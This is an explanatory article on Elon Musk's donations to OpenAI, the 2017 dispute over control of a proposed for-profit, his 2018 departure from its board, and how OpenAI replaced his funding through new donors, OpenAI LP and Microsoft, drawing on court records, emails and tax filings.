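# Elon Musk's 2018 departure from OpenAI's board and the end of his funding

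## What Musk gave OpenAI and when the payments stopped

OpenAI, the American artificial intelligence company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its main founders were Elon Musk, who runs the electric car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX; Sam Altman, who then worked at the startup accelerator Y Combinator; and the technologists Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. Musk was its largest early donor and left its board in February 2018. In 2024 he sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI, arguing that they had turned a charity he paid for into a business. The case went to trial in April 2026.

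Musk's quarterly cash grants to OpenAI ended about nine months before he left the board in 2018. He continued to pay for its offices for two and a half years after he left.

### The nonprofit and the $1 billion

OpenAI (2025) gave its version of the founding in counterclaims it filed against Musk that April. Altman brought Musk the idea in May 2015. In July the two had dinner with Brockman, Sutskever and others and discussed whether a new laboratory could keep up with DeepMind, Google's AI company. Musk later asked for a larger role, on condition that the laboratory not operate under Y Combinator, and the others agreed.

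The founders wanted "someone other than Google" to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work that people can do. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who heard the lawsuit in Oakland, quoted that phrase from their discussions in her January 15, 2026 ruling, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (available on FindLaw). The specific purpose of the nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., was to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology. The founders wrote that the technology would benefit the public, that the organization would seek to open-source it, and that nobody would run the charity for private gain. Musk and Altman became co-chairs.

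Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. In an email from late 2015, preserved in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Musk proposed announcing a $1 billion funding commitment instead, because he thought $100 million would look hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. "This is real," he wrote. "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide." When OpenAI launched that December, it announced that its donors had "committed $1 billion".

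The email supports reading the $1 billion as a sum the donors would contribute together, with Musk promising to make up any shortfall. Later accounts often describe it as a personal pledge by Musk, as do OpenAI's counterclaims. OpenAI received about $133 million in contributions from 2016 to 2020, so Musk would have owed about $867 million if the promise were read literally. But the email set no deadline or payment schedule.

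### The payment record

Gonzalez Rogers listed as undisputed that Musk gave OpenAI approximately $38 million. That included $5 million a quarter "from 2016 to 2017" and $12.7 million for leased office space from September 2016 to September 2020. Without the office money, the total is about $25 million, or five quarterly grants.

Courthouse News' *Musk testimony continues in OpenAI fight*, a report on the trial session of April 30, 2026, describes the quarterly payments as lasting "about one year". That is consistent with five payments, which at three-month intervals span twelve months from first to last. The judge's phrase about 2016 and 2017 could suggest two full years of grants, but eight quarterly payments of $5 million would total $40 million, more than Musk gave in all.

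Just under $10 million of the office money came after Musk resigned, so he had paid roughly $3 million while he sat on the board.

| Payment | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly grants | 2016 to spring 2017 | about $25 million |
| Office space, while on the board | September 2016 to February 2018 | roughly $3 million |
| Office space, after leaving the board | February 2018 to September 14, 2020 | just under $10 million |
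| Total | | about $38 million |

About a quarter of Musk's money therefore reached OpenAI after he left the board. His average monthly spending on its offices nearly doubled after he left.

### The route through YC.org and the donor-advised funds

In October 2025 OpenAI asked the judge for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. In its motion, OpenAI (2025) asserted that Musk "did not make any cash donations to OpenAI", a claim that depends on how his money reached the organization.

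When Musk began giving, OpenAI did not yet have 501(c)(3) status, the federal tax exemption that lets donors deduct their gifts. OpenAI asked him to pay YC.org, a Y Combinator nonprofit that acted as its fiscal sponsor, which is an established charity that accepts deductible donations for a project awaiting its own exemption and then funds the project. Before he paid, YC.org assured Musk that it would be able to grant the money to OpenAI. Musk had wanted to keep Y Combinator away from OpenAI, but the first grants passed through its nonprofit solely because of OpenAI's tax status.

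Once OpenAI had its exemption, Musk switched to donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor-advised fund is an account at a sponsoring charity. The donor gets a tax deduction immediately upon contributing, and the charity owns the money. The donor can recommend where the money goes but cannot take it back, and the charity has no legal duty to follow the recommendation. Musk's agreements included a warning that he would no longer control the assets.

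According to the ruling on FindLaw, neither side identified a case in which YC.org or a fund failed to pass Musk's money to OpenAI when he directed it to. Using intermediaries therefore doesn't change how much OpenAI received because of him. OpenAI's lawyers cited the arrangement to argue that he lacked standing to sue, but the judge rejected that argument at that stage. The arrangement also makes the timing of his contributions slightly less clear, because a donor can pay into such a fund well before the fund pays the charity.

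### Larger totals, and Musk's share

The highest figure came from Musk himself, who wrote on X in 2023 that he had donated $100 million. When OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt pressed him about this at the trial, he answered, "In strict monetary terms, I contributed $38 million," according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). Musk added that he had also contributed his reputation and ideas, and that OpenAI would not exist without him. That may well be right, but the amount he stated in court was still $62 million less than he had claimed in 2023.

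A second group of figures is just under $45 million. Musk claimed in his 2024 lawsuit that he gave $44.6 million over five years, according to Fortune (2024). OpenAI (2024) put the sum at "less than $45M" in a March 2024 post responding to his first suit. Gonzalez Rogers referred to Musk's "undisputed $44+ million donations" in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025). Two months later, Musk still claimed nearly $45 million in his amended complaint, according to Koenig's *Musk Doubles Down After OpenAI Drops For-Profit Transition* (2025).

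The lower number is more reliable. In March 2025 the judge had what she called a "cursory record", and "undisputed" meant only that nobody had challenged the amount. By January 2026 the two sides had exchanged documents and questioned witnesses under oath, and Musk later confirmed $38 million on the stand. The judge did not explain the difference of about $6 million. Noncash gifts might account for part of it, since Musk gave Tesla cars to several OpenAI employees, but that is a guess.

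OpenAI's financial figures also suggest that Musk gave $38 million rather than $44.6 million. Its lawyers, citing its tax filings, put all charitable contributions from 2016 to 2020 at about $133.2 million. In its March 2024 post, OpenAI said that donors other than Musk had given more than $90 million. Subtracting $38 million from the total leaves about $95 million from other donors, which is consistent with the post, while subtracting $44.6 million leaves less than $89 million, which is too little if both statements cover the same years.

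On these figures, Musk supplied about 29% of the nonprofit's contributions. But in November 2017 he complained to his co-founders that he "didn't expect to be 70% of the cash contributions", according to Brockman's notes of the meeting, which OpenAI published in *The truth Elon left out* (2026). He added that there were "all these names on the website and they haven't contributed".

Both percentages can be right, because they cover different periods. By November 2017 Musk had paid about $25 million in grants and perhaps $2 million or $3 million for offices. If that was 70% of the cash, OpenAI had received a little under $40 million, including some $11 million or $12 million from everyone else. It received more than another $90 million by the end of 2020, only about $10 million of it from Musk. His share fell because others gave much more after he had largely stopped. The 70% is only his own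 estimate, which he gave in a tense meeting and someone else wrote down.

### When the grants stopped

PBS, covering the trial, reported that Musk put about $38 million into OpenAI from December 2015 through May 2017. Some of that money must have come later, because he was still paying for offices in 2020. But May 2017 is consistent with the end of the quarterly grants, since five grants ending that month would have begun around May 2016.

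On that schedule, the next grant would have been due around August, but it never came. The last payment was in May, but Musk may have decided to stop at any time in the next three months. He stayed on the board until the following February.

Musk says he stopped the payments because he no longer trusted his co-founders. He testified before the trial that in 2017 he "started to suspect that he was being swindled", and that he then ended the quarterly payments. He suspected that Altman and Brockman really wanted a closed-source company built for maximum profit. At the trial he put it more mildly, saying he had begun to "get uncomfortable" with where the nonprofit was going and no longer wanted to give it $5 million a quarter, according to Courthouse News' *Elon Musk claims Sam Altman 'stole a charity' in OpenAI feud*.

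An email from August 2017 supports his account. Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk and acted as his liaison to OpenAI, sent him the corporate structure that Altman and Brockman were proposing. "This is very annoying," he replied. "Please encourage them to go start a company. I've had enough." He wrote this years before any lawsuit, around the time the next grant would have been due.

Other dates fit Musk's account less well. In mid-2017 he was himself telling his co-founders that a nonprofit might no longer be the right structure. That September, about four months after the last grant, he discussed setting up a for-profit company in a call with Brockman and Sutskever and told them he was "pretty excited about doing this with you". At the trial he called his co-founders' retreat from terms he thought they had accepted the "final straw", but that happened later in September, too late to have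 started the freeze. Distrust may explain why he never resumed the grants, but it explains less well why he first withheld one, unless the August email reflects a suspicion that had been growing since the spring.

OpenAI says Musk withheld funding to put pressure on it. In a March 2024 post, the company said he wanted majority equity, initial control of the board and the chief executive's job in a new for-profit, and that "in the middle of these discussions, he withheld funding". He was in a position to apply pressure. If he was supplying around 70% of the cash, a missed grant would hurt OpenAI whatever his motive, and the investor Reid Hoffman had to cover salaries in the gap.

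The dates are also a problem for this account. In a timeline published in December, OpenAI (2024) placed the founders' agreement on a for-profit in the summer of 2017 and Musk's demand for control in the fall. If the next grant was due in August, he missed it before he made that demand. He may already have wanted control, but the missed payment alone doesn't show why he missed it.

The evidence for pressure is much stronger from September onwards. On September 20 Musk emailed his co-founders that he would not fund OpenAI until they made "a firm commitment to stay". By OpenAI's account, Zilis told Brockman and Sutskever in early October that this commitment meant two more board seats for Musk, a promise not to quit for some time, and an agreement not to recruit OpenAI's staff away. The company writes that there was "a chance" he would start paying again if they accepted, which they never did.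 Musk's own testimony is similar. He said he was willing to keep funding OpenAI once he "understood what the forward structure was" and knew it would remain a nonprofit, open-source organization.

The two explanations overlap more than the parties suggest. A donor who has lost confidence may well hold back money until he gets the terms he wants, and by late September Musk was doing that. The dates don't clearly favor either side's account of the first missed grant. A message from June or July 2017 in which Musk gave his reason would be better evidence than anything either side has said since. Brockman's November notes also hint that Musk had expected to be one donor among several and was tired of providing most of the money, a simpler motive that neither side stresses.

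### The office payments

Musk kept paying for the offices throughout this period, which is hard to reconcile with either a complete loss of trust in 2017 or an all-out attempt to deprive OpenAI of money. When he resigned on February 20, 2018, he agreed to "continue to donate and advise". The donations that followed were for office space. The $38 million total is too small to include a sixth quarterly grant, so those grants never resumed.

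Musk's last payment is dated September 14, 2020. He testified that he stopped because he no longer trusted Altman after OpenAI gave Microsoft an exclusive license to GPT-3, the language model it had released that June. The timing is consistent with his explanation. In September he also wrote publicly that the deal seemed "like the opposite of open" and that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI.

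## The 2017 dispute over control and the reasons given for the exit

The founders began discussing a for-profit because of the cost of the computing power needed to train AI. On July 12, 2017, Sutskever emailed Musk and Brockman a plan, which OpenAI published in December 2024. The laboratory had 600 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train neural networks, and Sutskever wanted 5,000 as soon as possible. He estimated that this would require at most $12 million in capital, plus $5 million to $6 million in running costs over the next year. Hardware spending would then have to grow exponentially every year, though he thought AGI could "ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware".

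Sutskever argued that AI breakthroughs had usually come from models that take seven to ten days to train. Researchers struggle to keep track of longer experiments and improve on them, so what they can discover is limited by how much computing they can do in that time. Universities had kept pace with companies because nobody could speed up a single experiment by spreading it over many GPUs, but by 2017 Google and Facebook could. Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI groups, had about 100,000 GPUs, twenty times as many as he was asking for.

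Musk's grants of $20 million a year would have just covered the first step, 5,000 GPUs for $17 million or $18 million, but OpenAI also had 55 employees to pay. OpenAI could have bought the GPUs without a for-profit, but the founders were worried about the costs that would follow. At $20 million a year, raising $10 billion would have taken 500 years.

Musk had doubted the nonprofit structure from the start. In November 2015 he told Altman that it was "probably better to have a standard C corp" (an ordinary company) "with a parallel nonprofit". On July 21, 2017 he forwarded an article about China's AI ambitions and called it "maybe another reason to change course". Brockman agreed and proposed that OpenAI remain a nonprofit until the end of 2017, become a for-profit working on AI research and hardware in 2018, and later turn into a government project. Three weeks later an OpenAI program beat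 the world's best players at the one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2. Musk wrote that night that it was "time to make the next step for OpenAI" and called the win "the triggering event".

### The equity and board terms

In the negotiation that followed, Zilis acted as a go-between for people who, she testified at the trial, were "kind of bad at speaking together sometimes" (Fortune, 2026).

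Zilis's email of August 28, which Musk found "very annoying", listed seven questions that Brockman and Sutskever still wanted to settle, according to the *OpenAI email archives*. Their one firm condition was that nobody should have absolute control of AGI if the company created it. They would let Musk run the company for the first two or three years if a binding agreement then distributed the power. They also wanted his control to depend on how much time he gave the company. Zilis thought they would accept near full control if he worked five to ten hours a week, and less if he worked less.

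The talks continued after Musk replied that he'd had enough. On September 4 Zilis and Brockman exchanged texts about his terms, and one of them wrote that he "sounded fairly non-negotiable on his equity being between 50-60" percent. OpenAI names Zilis as the writer, while the *OpenAI email archives* name Brockman. The figure is secondhand either way, but it fits a September 13 email in which Musk described the company's first investment round as "supermajority me". OpenAI also recalls him saying on a call that he did not care about equity personally but needed $80 billion to build a city on Mars.

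In the September 13 email, Musk also proposed a board structure. The investors in that first round, chiefly Musk, would appoint four directors. Common shareholders would elect three, who in practice would be Brockman, Sutskever and Altman. Musk wrote that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". New investors and independent directors would join until the board had twelve members, or more likely sixteen.

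| Board size | Musk's four seats | The other founders' three seats |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 57% | 43% |
| 12 | 33% | 25% |
| 16 | 25% | 19% |

Musk called 25% his minimum comfort level. Under these numbers, he would have lost his majority when an eighth director joined, so the plan looks much milder than a demand for permanent control.

But he also proposed that a new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed. On a board of seven, that means six votes, so Musk's four appointees could have blocked any expansion. The same rule applied to removing directors, so his majority would have ended quickly only if he allowed it. The other founders could also have blocked new directors, but that would have left his majority in place. Musk seems not to have thought of the rule as a way to keep control. He wrote that he was "super tired", that boards of good people were reasonable,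 and that single votes almost never mattered.

Musk also wanted to be chief executive. A week later, Brockman and Sutskever reminded him that he had said he hated being a CEO but needed the title so that everyone would know he was in charge. Because they said this directly to him at the time, it is better evidence than OpenAI's later summaries.

On September 15 Musk's wealth manager, Jared Birchall, registered a company for him called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. It was a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose), which the founders called a "B-corp". According to the notes OpenAI published, Musk said in his call with Brockman and Sutskever that month that he would look into the B-corp process the next day.

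Both sides rely on that call. In the ruling on FindLaw, Gonzalez Rogers wrote that Musk insisted throughout the discussions that OpenAI remain a "philanthropic endeavor". According to the notes, he asked how to move from a nonprofit to something "essentially philanthropic" that would legally be a company. He added that he would not shut the nonprofit down and that it should survive "in some form". So in September 2017 Musk wanted the company to keep a charitable purpose and the charity to continue, but he was not defending a pure nonprofit.

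### September 20

Brockman and Sutskever pulled back when the deal was close. On September 20, Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts" that he and Brockman had both signed. They wrote that they had nearly made their final commitment the day before and then realized they had made a mistake.

They told Musk they wanted to work with him so much that they would give up equity and personal control and make themselves easy to fire. They objected that, if the company succeeded, the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he did not want that, but the negotiation had convinced them that control mattered a great deal to him. Musk had argued that their ability to quit was their greatest power, but they thought a company on the verge of AGI would matter more than anyone who might leave it. They shared Musk's fear that Demis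 Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship", and they saw no sense in building a company that would let Musk do the same.

They had doubts about Altman as well. "We don't understand why the CEO title is so important to you," they wrote to him, adding that his stated reasons had changed and asking whether AGI was really his main motivation. They also admitted that they had kept quiet about control because they expected their own equity to pay off within two or three years. The email supports OpenAI's shorter accounts, which present a principled refusal of Musk's demands, but its writers were also worried about both candidates for chief executive and embarrassed about their own motives.

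Musk replied nine minutes later that he would not fund OpenAI until they committed to stay. He told them to either "go do something on your own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit". Otherwise, he said, he was a fool "providing free funding for you to create a startup".

Musk wrote again at 3:08 p.m., according to the timestamps in the *OpenAI email archives*, to say that this was "not an ultimatum to accept what was discussed before", since those terms were no longer on offer. Musk's case is strongest here because he was no longer asking for control of a for-profit, and one of the two choices he offered was the nonprofit he had been paying for. OpenAI can answer that he made the offer only after his co-founders had refused him control, and that it came with a threat to an organization that depended on his money.

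Altman replied the next morning that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit. But Zilis told Musk on September 22 that Altman had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever, found some of their behavior "childish", and was taking ten days away to decide how much he wanted to work with them.

### Tesla and the coin offering

According to the account OpenAI published in January 2026, Zilis told Brockman and Sutskever in October 2017 that Musk might still consider a joint for-profit, but not for another six to nine months. He wanted distance from the negotiation and time to increase production of Tesla's Model 3. A few weeks later, Musk told them it was fortunate that the company had never been formed, because it could not have raised enough money.

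Musk proposed instead that OpenAI join Tesla. OpenAI says the offer included an immediate budget of a billion dollars, which was fifty times his annual grants, with exponential growth to follow. OpenAI's staff did not want to work at Tesla, and Brockman and Sutskever had already objected in September that Tesla's duty to its shareholders did not match OpenAI's mission.

At the trial, lawyers went through texts to Altman from Musk's aide Sam Teller. According to *The Verge*'s coverage, reposted as *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, Teller wrote that Musk was "very open" to Altman joining Tesla's board as part of a deal. Teller added that Musk was committed to a stronger AI team at Tesla "regardless of how these conversations about OpenAI shake out". Altman testified that he took this as a "lightweight threat". It could equally have been fair warning to Musk's co-founders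 that he might become a competitor.

The other founders looked for money elsewhere, and by January 2018 they were considering an initial coin offering (ICO), a sale of digital tokens to the public. OpenAI says that in mid-January Musk agreed an ICO should raise $10 billion through a for-profit subsidiary, and told the other founders they had solved the long-term funding problem. His surviving emails neither confirm nor contradict this. When Altman wrote on January 21 that the safety team had concerns and that he wanted to consult all the staff, Musk replied only "Absolutely".

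Ten days later Musk refused to support an ICO, which he thought would make OpenAI and everyone involved lose their credibility. On January 31 Andrej Karpathy, whom he had hired away from OpenAI to work at Tesla, sent him a chart of papers submitted to a leading machine learning conference. Google had 83, and the top universities had 20 to 30 each. Within 42 minutes Musk wrote to his co-founders that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google".

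In this email Musk saw two possible paths, "a major expansion of OpenAI and a major expansion of Tesla AI", and suggested perhaps doing both. OpenAI's timeline summarizes the email as a warning that OpenAI would certainly fail unless it merged into Tesla, which Musk did not write. He thought expanding OpenAI would take far more donated money and a stronger board. He also said he had been disengaged in recent months because he was unhappy with how the others had managed things. He would do much more if they fixed the problems, but otherwise he would "drop to near zero and publicly reduce my association". He left the board three weeks later.

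Brockman replied that evening that the best future was a major expansion of OpenAI. He wrote that potential backers were willing to donate and that there was a "very large appetite" for investing.

Shortly before midnight Karpathy sent Musk a longer argument. He wrote that OpenAI was "burning cash" and could not reach Google's scale on its current funding. Becoming a for-profit could attract investors, he argued, but building a product would distract from research. The most promising option he could think of was for OpenAI "to attach to Tesla as its cash cow". OpenAI's researchers would help Tesla finish a self-driving system, and Tesla's extra car and truck sales would pay for AI research.

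Musk forwarded Karpathy's email to Sutskever and Brockman at 3:52 a.m. on February 1. "Andrej is exactly right," he wrote, and Tesla was "the only path that could even hope to hold a candle to Google", though its chances were small as well. The afternoon before, he had still considered expanding OpenAI a possible path. In the ruling on FindLaw, Gonzalez Rogers attributes the "cash cow" proposal to Musk, who endorsed it, but Karpathy wrote it.

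### The resignation

OpenAI announced Musk's departure on February 20, 2018, midway through a post welcoming new donors. OpenAI (2018) wrote that he had promised to keep donating and advising, and that his exit would "eliminate a potential future conflict" because Tesla was becoming more focused on AI. Huddleston (2018) reported the same reason in Fortune the next day, in *Elon Musk Is Leaving the Board of an AI Safety Group*. Neither OpenAI's post nor the excerpted news report mentioned a dispute over control.

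Musk's explanation to staff the same day had a different emphasis. According to OpenAI, he told them at a farewell meeting to pursue the path they saw to raising billions of dollars a year. He said he would work on advanced AI at Tesla, which he believed was the only company that could raise that much money.

On March 25, Zilis told Musk he was "still technically on the board" and suggested a one-line resignation effective February 20. OpenAI's lawyers later gave the effective date as February 21.

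### Why he left

Tesla's conflict with OpenAI began before Musk resigned. OpenAI says that early in 2017 Musk asked it to send people to help fix Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Sutskever, Brockman, Karpathy and the engineer Scott Gray spent significant time on it. Musk, who co-chaired the charity's board, then recruited Karpathy, a prominent OpenAI researcher, to Tesla.

Musk's correspondence with Zilis indicates that Tesla kept recruiting after he left. In her March 25 email, she reported that Karpathy had three candidates and might bring one or two to meet Musk that Tuesday. Karpathy was also drafting a possible announcement that would present Tesla as a "full-stack AI lab". She did not say where the candidates worked, so the email is evidence that Tesla was building a rival team but not that it was taking more people from OpenAI. In April she told Musk she had moved most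 of her OpenAI hours to Tesla and Neuralink, his brain-implant company. Fortune reported that she once asked him whether to stay "close and friendly" with OpenAI or disassociate from it.

A conflict of interest explains why Musk could not comfortably keep his roles at both Tesla and OpenAI, but not why he gave up OpenAI. His emails of January 31 and February 1 show that he thought it would lose to Google. They are the best evidence of his thinking because he wrote them within three weeks of leaving and years before anyone sued. He had a motive to exaggerate, since a gloomy view of OpenAI helped his case for moving it into Tesla. But he was still predicting failure in December 2018, long after the merger talks had ended, which suggests he believed what he wrote.

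OpenAI has usually given more weight to control. "When he didn't get majority equity and full control, he walked away," the company wrote in 2024. Altman testified in 2026 that the co-founders felt no single person should control AGI and that Musk was not a good fit, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). The September documents leave little doubt that the for-profit talks failed over control, but this does not explain why Musk stayed for five months after withdrawing his terms on September 20. In January he asked for more donations and better directors, not for a majority.

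Control probably mattered in February 2018 too. Musk ran Tesla, so merging OpenAI with it would have given him much of the authority his co-founders had refused him in September 2017. He left after they rejected the merger too. In a January 2026 post, OpenAI attributes his exit to his belief that it could not raise enough money, and admits that in November 2017 his co-founders had privately considered removing him from the board.

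Musk has stressed distrust as his explanation in court, but it explains the end of his funding better than his resignation. In his September 20 email he plainly writes as a donor who thinks others are using him, and he meant the conditions he set in October to tie Brockman and Sutskever to the nonprofit. By January 31 his complaint was about management and scale. He did not yet know what Brockman had been writing in his private notes, and he told the same people he had "a lot of respect for your abilities and accomplishments". He then agreed to keep donating and advising, which would be strange if he was sure they were swindling him.

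Musk publicly explained his exit on Twitter in February 2019, a few weeks before OpenAI announced its for-profit arm. OpenAI had just drawn attention by withholding the full version of a text generator it considered open to misuse, and Musk was making clear that he had not been closely involved for more than a year. *Elon Musk Left OpenAI to Focus on Tesla, SpaceX* (Gismatullin, 2019) reported that he had needed to focus on "a painfully large number of engineering & manufacturing problems" at the two companies. Futurism's *Elon Musk* quoted him as saying that he also "didn't agree with some of what" the OpenAI team wanted to do. His account of limited involvement matches his January 2018 remark about having trouble engaging. The workload explanation also predated the tweets, since Zilis had cited the Model 3 in October 2017.

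Most of these reasons are compatible, and several follow from one another. Musk's co-founders would not give him control of a new company or join Tesla, which he already controlled, and he did not believe they could raise enough money on their own. He chose to pursue AI at Tesla, which worsened his conflict of interest, and he also had car factories to run. His loss of confidence in OpenAI is the best-documented immediate reason for his exit, and the failure to agree on control was the underlying reason.

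The farewell meeting is the hardest thing to reconcile with the account Musk later gave in court. He encouraged his co-founders to raise billions of dollars a year, which is odd if he left because he suspected them of wanting a for-profit business. He may have expected the money to come from donors, as he had proposed on January 31, although Brockman had told him that same night that people were much keener to invest than to donate.

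## How OpenAI replaced the money: new donors, OpenAI LP and Microsoft

OpenAI sought donors before investors. After meeting Musk in November 2017, Brockman and Sutskever decided to raise money for the nonprofit for a while to see how much they could get. In notes that OpenAI published, Brockman estimated that it would need at most $150 million for 2018. Musk's grants had been $20 million a year, about 13% of that amount.

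Musk's money looks more important when compared with smaller totals. OpenAI's fundraising goal for 2018 was $100 million, according to Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered Altman's testimony for The Verge, and it spent $51.5 million that year. Musk's $20 million was a fifth of the goal and nearly two fifths of the spending. Brockman also wrote that more dollars "right now" would not make OpenAI move faster. Brockman's $150 million seems to have been for the growth he expected after two research results, a dexterous robot hand and a win at the full five-player version of Dota 2.

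### The replacement donors

Altman testified that the end of the grants left OpenAI with "an extremely short runway of cash", and its accounts support this. OpenAI began 2018 with $6.5 million in cash, according to *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, Siviq's rendering of its 2018 tax return. That would have lasted less than three months at the 2017 rate of spending, and about six weeks at the 2018 rate.

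But OpenAI also had a $20 million pledge, equal to a full year of Musk's grants. It disclosed in *Schedule O*, a supplement to the same return, that a donor had made the pledge in 2017 and paid it in 2018. OpenAI did not name the donor, who was almost certainly not Musk, since he gave less than $10 million after leaving the board.

Hoffman supplied the best-known bridge. According to Big Think, Altman told him, "Elon is cutting off his support," and asked what to do. Hoffman committed another $10 million and offered to help raise more. In the February 2018 post that announced Musk's exit, OpenAI wrote that Hoffman was "significantly increasing his contribution". It also welcomed several new donors:

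- Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur
- Gabe Newell, the head of the video game company Valve
- Michael Seibel of Y Combinator
- Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype
- Ashton Eaton and Brianne Theisen-Eaton, both Olympic athletes

Lopatto and Field's list of the biggest donors of 2018 includes Newell, Hoffman's Aphorism Foundation, Good Ventures (the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz), Amazon Web Services and Alameda Research, Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm. It also includes Fidelity Charitable, which runs donor-advised funds, so who recommended that gift remains unknown.

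The nonprofit's tax filings, collected in ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, give the yearly totals:

| Year | Contributions | Expenses | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13.8 million | $11.2 million | $2.6 million |
| 2017 | $33.2 million | $28.7 million | $7.1 million |
| 2018 | $49.9 million | $51.5 million | $2.2 million |
| 2019 | $33.6 million | $3.3 million | $30.8 million |
| 2020 | $2.7 million | $13.0 million | $21.3 million |

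Contributions more than doubled in 2017, the year Musk's grants stopped, and rose by another half in 2018. Other donors therefore more than replaced his cash within a year. But spending grew faster than contributions in 2018, by 80%. Pay and benefits took $15.4 million that year, and rent, legal fees, travel and other overheads took about $5 million. Most of the remaining $31 million or so probably went on computing. If so, OpenAI's computing bill alone was well above what Musk had been giving each year.

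The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported Altman's testimony that he and Brockman raised about $50 million from donors, which matches the $49.9 million in the 2018 return. But $20 million of that was the pledge from the year before. Without it, OpenAI brought in about $30 million in 2018, less than a third of its goal. Altman's argument that donations were falling short is stronger with these figures than with the ones he gave in court.

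Most of OpenAI's staff and costs had moved to OpenAI LP, whose spending does not appear in the charity's return, so the low expenses for 2019 do not mean that OpenAI shrank.

### The emails of December 2018

On December 17, 2018, Altman sent Musk a research update and said he was working on a deal to move OpenAI's computing from Google to Microsoft. He offered to talk about fundraising and said OpenAI should have "enough for the next ~2 years even with aggressive growth".

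That is hard to reconcile with the accounts. Even at the 2018 rate, two years of spending would have cost about $103 million, and the nonprofit finished the year with $18.9 million in cash, enough for about four months. Altman must have been counting money the nonprofit had not yet received. He had a draft term sheet for OpenAI LP by the end of August, so he probably meant commitments from its first investors, though he may have meant further pledges from donors. The email is therefore weak evidence that donations had solved the problem.

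Musk first answered "Sounds good". Nine days later he wrote to Sutskever and Brockman that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough. "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it," he added. In the same email, which OpenAI published in 2024, he estimated that OpenAI had a 0% chance of being relevant next to Google and DeepMind unless its execution and resources changed dramatically.

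Altman was talking about covering OpenAI's expenses and Musk about catching up with Google, so both could have been right. Several hundred million dollars was more than OpenAI ever raised in donations. By Musk's own standard, resuming his $20 million a year would have made almost no difference. He did not write where the billions he thought OpenAI needed should come from.

### How OpenAI LP worked

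OpenAI announced its for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, on March 11, 2019. It said it would need to invest billions of dollars in the coming years in cloud computing, supercomputers and staff (OpenAI, 2019). The subsidiary could sell stakes to investors and give employees startup-like equity. The equity would help OpenAI keep staff, a need that had little to do with Musk. Brockman had told him in January 2018 that OpenAI was losing people almost entirely over pay.

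The nonprofit's board controlled the partnership. Investors and employees signed agreements that put OpenAI's charter, its published statement of principles, ahead of their returns. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at one time, and those who did could not vote on decisions, such as payouts, where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Three of the eight directors, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, worked for the partnership. Hoffman was one of the five who did not, but his charitable foundation was among the first investors.

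Khosla Ventures, Vinod Khosla's venture capital firm, also invested. It paid $50 million for 5% of a company valued at $1 billion, according to *OpenAI's original VC bet* (Lazarus, 2026). Khosla said that this was twice the largest initial check he had written in 40 years, and that he sent his investors a letter apologizing for how "foolhardy" the deal looked.

OpenAI called the arrangement a "capped-profit" company. Its first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. Khosla's limit was therefore $5 billion. With a 5% share and no dilution, he would have reached it only after the partnership had paid out $100 billion. TechCrunch reported on the day of the announcement that some people worried OpenAI would end up no different from other AI startups.

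OpenAI expected later investors to accept lower caps on their returns, and they did. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post, reports that each investor negotiated its own cap and that Altman said in 2021 that the multiple was in "single digits now".

The caps on returns to investors and employees totaled "north of $250 billion", according to the ruling on FindLaw, and the nonprofit would share in the profits only after that much had been paid out. The total must include far more than the first round, because 100 times the entire $1 billion valuation would be only $100 billion. OpenAI defended the caps by saying that, if it succeeded, it would create orders of magnitude more value than it owed to investors and staff. The nonprofit had control from the first day, but OpenAI would have to become one of the most lucrative companies ever before the nonprofit received any of the profits.

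The partnership also received "substantially all" of the intellectual property that the nonprofit had developed. OpenAI's announcement said that "most of our staff", about 100 people, were in the partnership. The judge wrote that all the employees went, but the nonprofit still paid a few technical and policy staff in 2020. Nearly everything that donors had paid for up to then now belonged to a company with private investors, and the charity's protection was its control of that company. This transfer is the core of Musk's complaint.

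Donations dried up soon afterwards. The nonprofit received $2.7 million in 2020 and about $3,000 in 2021.

### Microsoft

In 2016, while Musk was still co-chair, Microsoft supplied OpenAI with computing at a discount, and in return OpenAI named it as a sponsor. An internal Microsoft presentation from that August described OpenAI as a nonprofit that did not need to make a financial return.

In March 2018, a few weeks after Musk resigned, Altman told Microsoft that he planned a commercial venture to sell AI training hardware and related services. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, circulated the plan, and the company's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, replied, "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?" He added that he could not imagine that they had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could build a "closed, for profit thing on its back".

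Scott was guessing about the donors, and Musk at least knew that his co-founders had been considering a for-profit in 2017. Still, Scott's email is some of the best evidence on Musk's side. Scott wrote it six years before the first lawsuit, to colleagues at a company that stood to gain from the plan. Only weeks before the email, Brockman had told Musk that OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit.

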